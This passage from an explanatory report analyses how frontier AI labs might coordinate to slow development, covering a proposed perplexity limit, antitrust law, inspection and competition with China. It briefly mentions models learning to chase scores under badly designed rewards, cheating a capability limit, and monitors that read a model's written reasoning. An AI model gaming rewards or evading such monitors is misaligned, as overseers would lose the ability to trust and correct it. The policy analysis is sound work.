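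Pachocki wants developers to commit to a limit, based on this and other measures, and to cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he also published the company's scores since GPT-3.5, though he acknowledged that they would show competitors more clearly where it stood. Altman said he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

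Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take a lab almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Negotiators who spent half a year on a limit of 0.70 might therefore find that a lab had already passed it. OpenAI attributes the faster improvement mainly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only partly to AI's help.

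Anthropic replied on 4 December through its co-founder Jared Kaplan, who had worked at OpenAI on scaling laws that predict the same measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own scores over time and wrote that he was "responding in kind". Because he named OpenAI's article as the reason, this is strong evidence, by the standard used earlier for safety practices, that one lab's openness influenced a rival. It is also a rare case of Anthropic following OpenAI's example.

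However, Kaplan did not accept the measure as a sufficient basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward good answers, can make a model much more capable without changing its score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for three OpenAI models. They include ratings on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where higher is better:

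| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also worried that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning to get around the limit, and that badly designed rewards would teach models to chase scores. He prefers a mix of measures, including tests of finished models, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

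Independent reviewers were only slightly more favourable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought such a limit would do good, but less than other ways of slowing down. They also thought it would be easy to cheat, since a model built without the letter Z, for example, could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. Comparing companies' results is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's test text comes from its own private code, which it would presumably have to give to competitors for them all to take the same test.

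Each company criticised the other's preferred measure, and each may have picked the one that would hold it back least. But Kaplan's objection is sound whatever his motive, and Pachocki had himself listed progress after this first stage of training among the problems with his proposal. By early December, the two companies had exchanged data and agreed on the aim, but not on a number.

### What competition law allows

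Even if Altman and Amodei trusted each other, they could not simply sign a contract to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually rule an agreement between competitors to restrict output illegal without asking whether it did any good, which lawyers call the *per se* rule. For most other agreements, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead applies these rules to four ways of pausing together that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described in 2023.

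| Arrangement | What a lab has to rely on | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself to pause | Its ability to survive if others carry on | Little |
| Labs sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a danger test | The other labs' honesty, and the outside tester | Considerable, because courts may apply the *per se* rule |
| Each lab signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one model fails | The auditor's competence and access | Uncertain, since a court might weigh the benefits |
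| A law requires labs to pause | Equal enforcement by the government | None under competition law |

OpenAI's assist clause falls between acting alone and agreeing with a competitor. If OpenAI merely stopped competing, it would be acting alone. But it also promised to assist the other project, which would presumably have to agree to this, and a court might see that as two competitors agreeing to restrict output.

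The law may explain the form of the November and December proposals. As Kaplan described Pachocki's idea, labs would "individually" use the measure and "each adopt" common limits. Companies that publicly announce similar limits, without promising each other anything, face less legal risk than companies that negotiate. But such limits are also less reassuring, because each company can drop its own without breaking a promise to anyone.

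Amodei wants governments to host the discussions and to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A signal of support from the White House would not be enough to protect the labs, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue under the Sherman Act. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024. Felstead, who supports such reforms, argues that companies may avoid lawful cooperation just because they fear an investigation.

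Competition law is a real but limited obstacle to the labs slowing down together. The legal risk arises when competitors agree to build or sell less. No competition law stops a company from slowing down by itself, admitting inspectors or publishing its data. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

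### How far inspection can replace trust

A lab does not have to trust a rival's character if it can find out quickly that the rival has broken a promise. Suppose a joint pause is worth 1 to a lab if its rival keeps to it, and costs the lab 4 if the rival cheats and nobody notices. If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the lab goes back to work and neither gains nor loses. Let p be the chance that the rival keeps its word and q the chance that inspectors would catch it cheating. Pausing is worthwhile if

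p > 4 × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Without inspectors, the lab has to be more than 80 per cent confident that its rival will keep to the pause. If inspectors would catch nine cheats in ten, 29 per cent confidence is enough. The numbers are invented, but they show how a lab could accept a pause with a rival it expected to cheat. Inspection also helps with a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress.

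Amodei's plan relies on inspection. Evaluators would have access to offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish what they found, with limited exceptions for security and confidentiality. A founder who left his employer over trust may well prefer inspection to another promise from a chief executive.

Rivals would still have to trust the evaluators and accept gaps in what they publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had redacted a lot of METR's November review. He thought the details of what had made Anthropic faster were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for speeding up. That is a good reason to withhold them, but without them OpenAI could not check METR's conclusions for itself. Evaluators also cannot enforce a limit on speed that nobody has adopted. As of December, they could report publicly on whether Anthropic was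 following its own rules, but they had no common rule to apply to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Investors, Washington and China

Investors are a bigger obstacle to pausing alone than to pausing together. If all labs slowed equally, none would fall behind the others, which is why Amodei argues that coordination need not weaken a company's commercial position. Shareholders who invested expecting rapid growth might still object. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* asks whether Anthropic, now publicly traded, would accept a shared cap.

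The US government could make a pause lawful, check that companies complied, and bind those that did not want to slow down. The Trump administration has instead encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successor, and for power to block the training of models that lack adequate safeguards. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that the plan does nothing to control the officials who would hold this power. He also thought rules written for labs with many lawyers would help those labs keep newcomers out. This suspicion of Anthropic's motives comes from outside the frontier labs, so a reconciliation between Amodei and Altman would not remove it.

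China limits how long American labs could wait, even if they all agreed to slow down. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. Under that condition, the labs could delay together for at most about four to nine times Anthropic's six weeks, unless China also slowed down or export controls on chips widened the lead. He also warns that an authoritarian government might cheat in secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Competition with China is therefore a stronger reason to keep a pause short than to reject one altogether.

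### How much of the difficulty is distrust

The events of late 2026 suggest that these labs can cooperate despite their distrust. Altman publicly agreed with a man who had accused OpenAI's leadership of dishonesty three months earlier. Musk, who had sued OpenAI and founded a competitor, supported the same call. Public agreement requires little of a lab, but OpenAI and Anthropic also made a concession by publishing data that labs normally keep secret. In early December the two companies joined Google, Microsoft and others in urging a rapid move to stronger encryption, although nothing in Zvi's account of that statement suggests that it required anyone to slow down.

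Google and Anthropic have no known agreement to slow down together, though they should have found it easiest to do so if distrust between founders were the main obstacle. Anthropic's founders did not leave Google in protest, and Google's parent owns almost a tenth of Anthropic. Competition law and the lack of a common measure affect the two companies just as they affect OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's releases in October and November suggest that it was not waiting for other labs.

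Distrust probably makes agreement slower and more expensive, since it leads each side to ask for inspectors when a promise might otherwise have been enough. It also affects how rivals interpret a proposal. Amodei admits that Anthropic can raise standards more effectively when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practice. If the leading lab asks for a slower race, a rival may suspect that the leader wants to keep its lead, much as OpenAI could suspect Musk's motives when he signed the 2023 pause letter while setting up xAI.

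Distrust is hardest to overcome with a lab that shows outsiders nothing. Safe Superintelligence has no known embedded evaluators and has not published its training scores. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to stop at the same limit, neither could tell whether Safe Superintelligence had already passed it.
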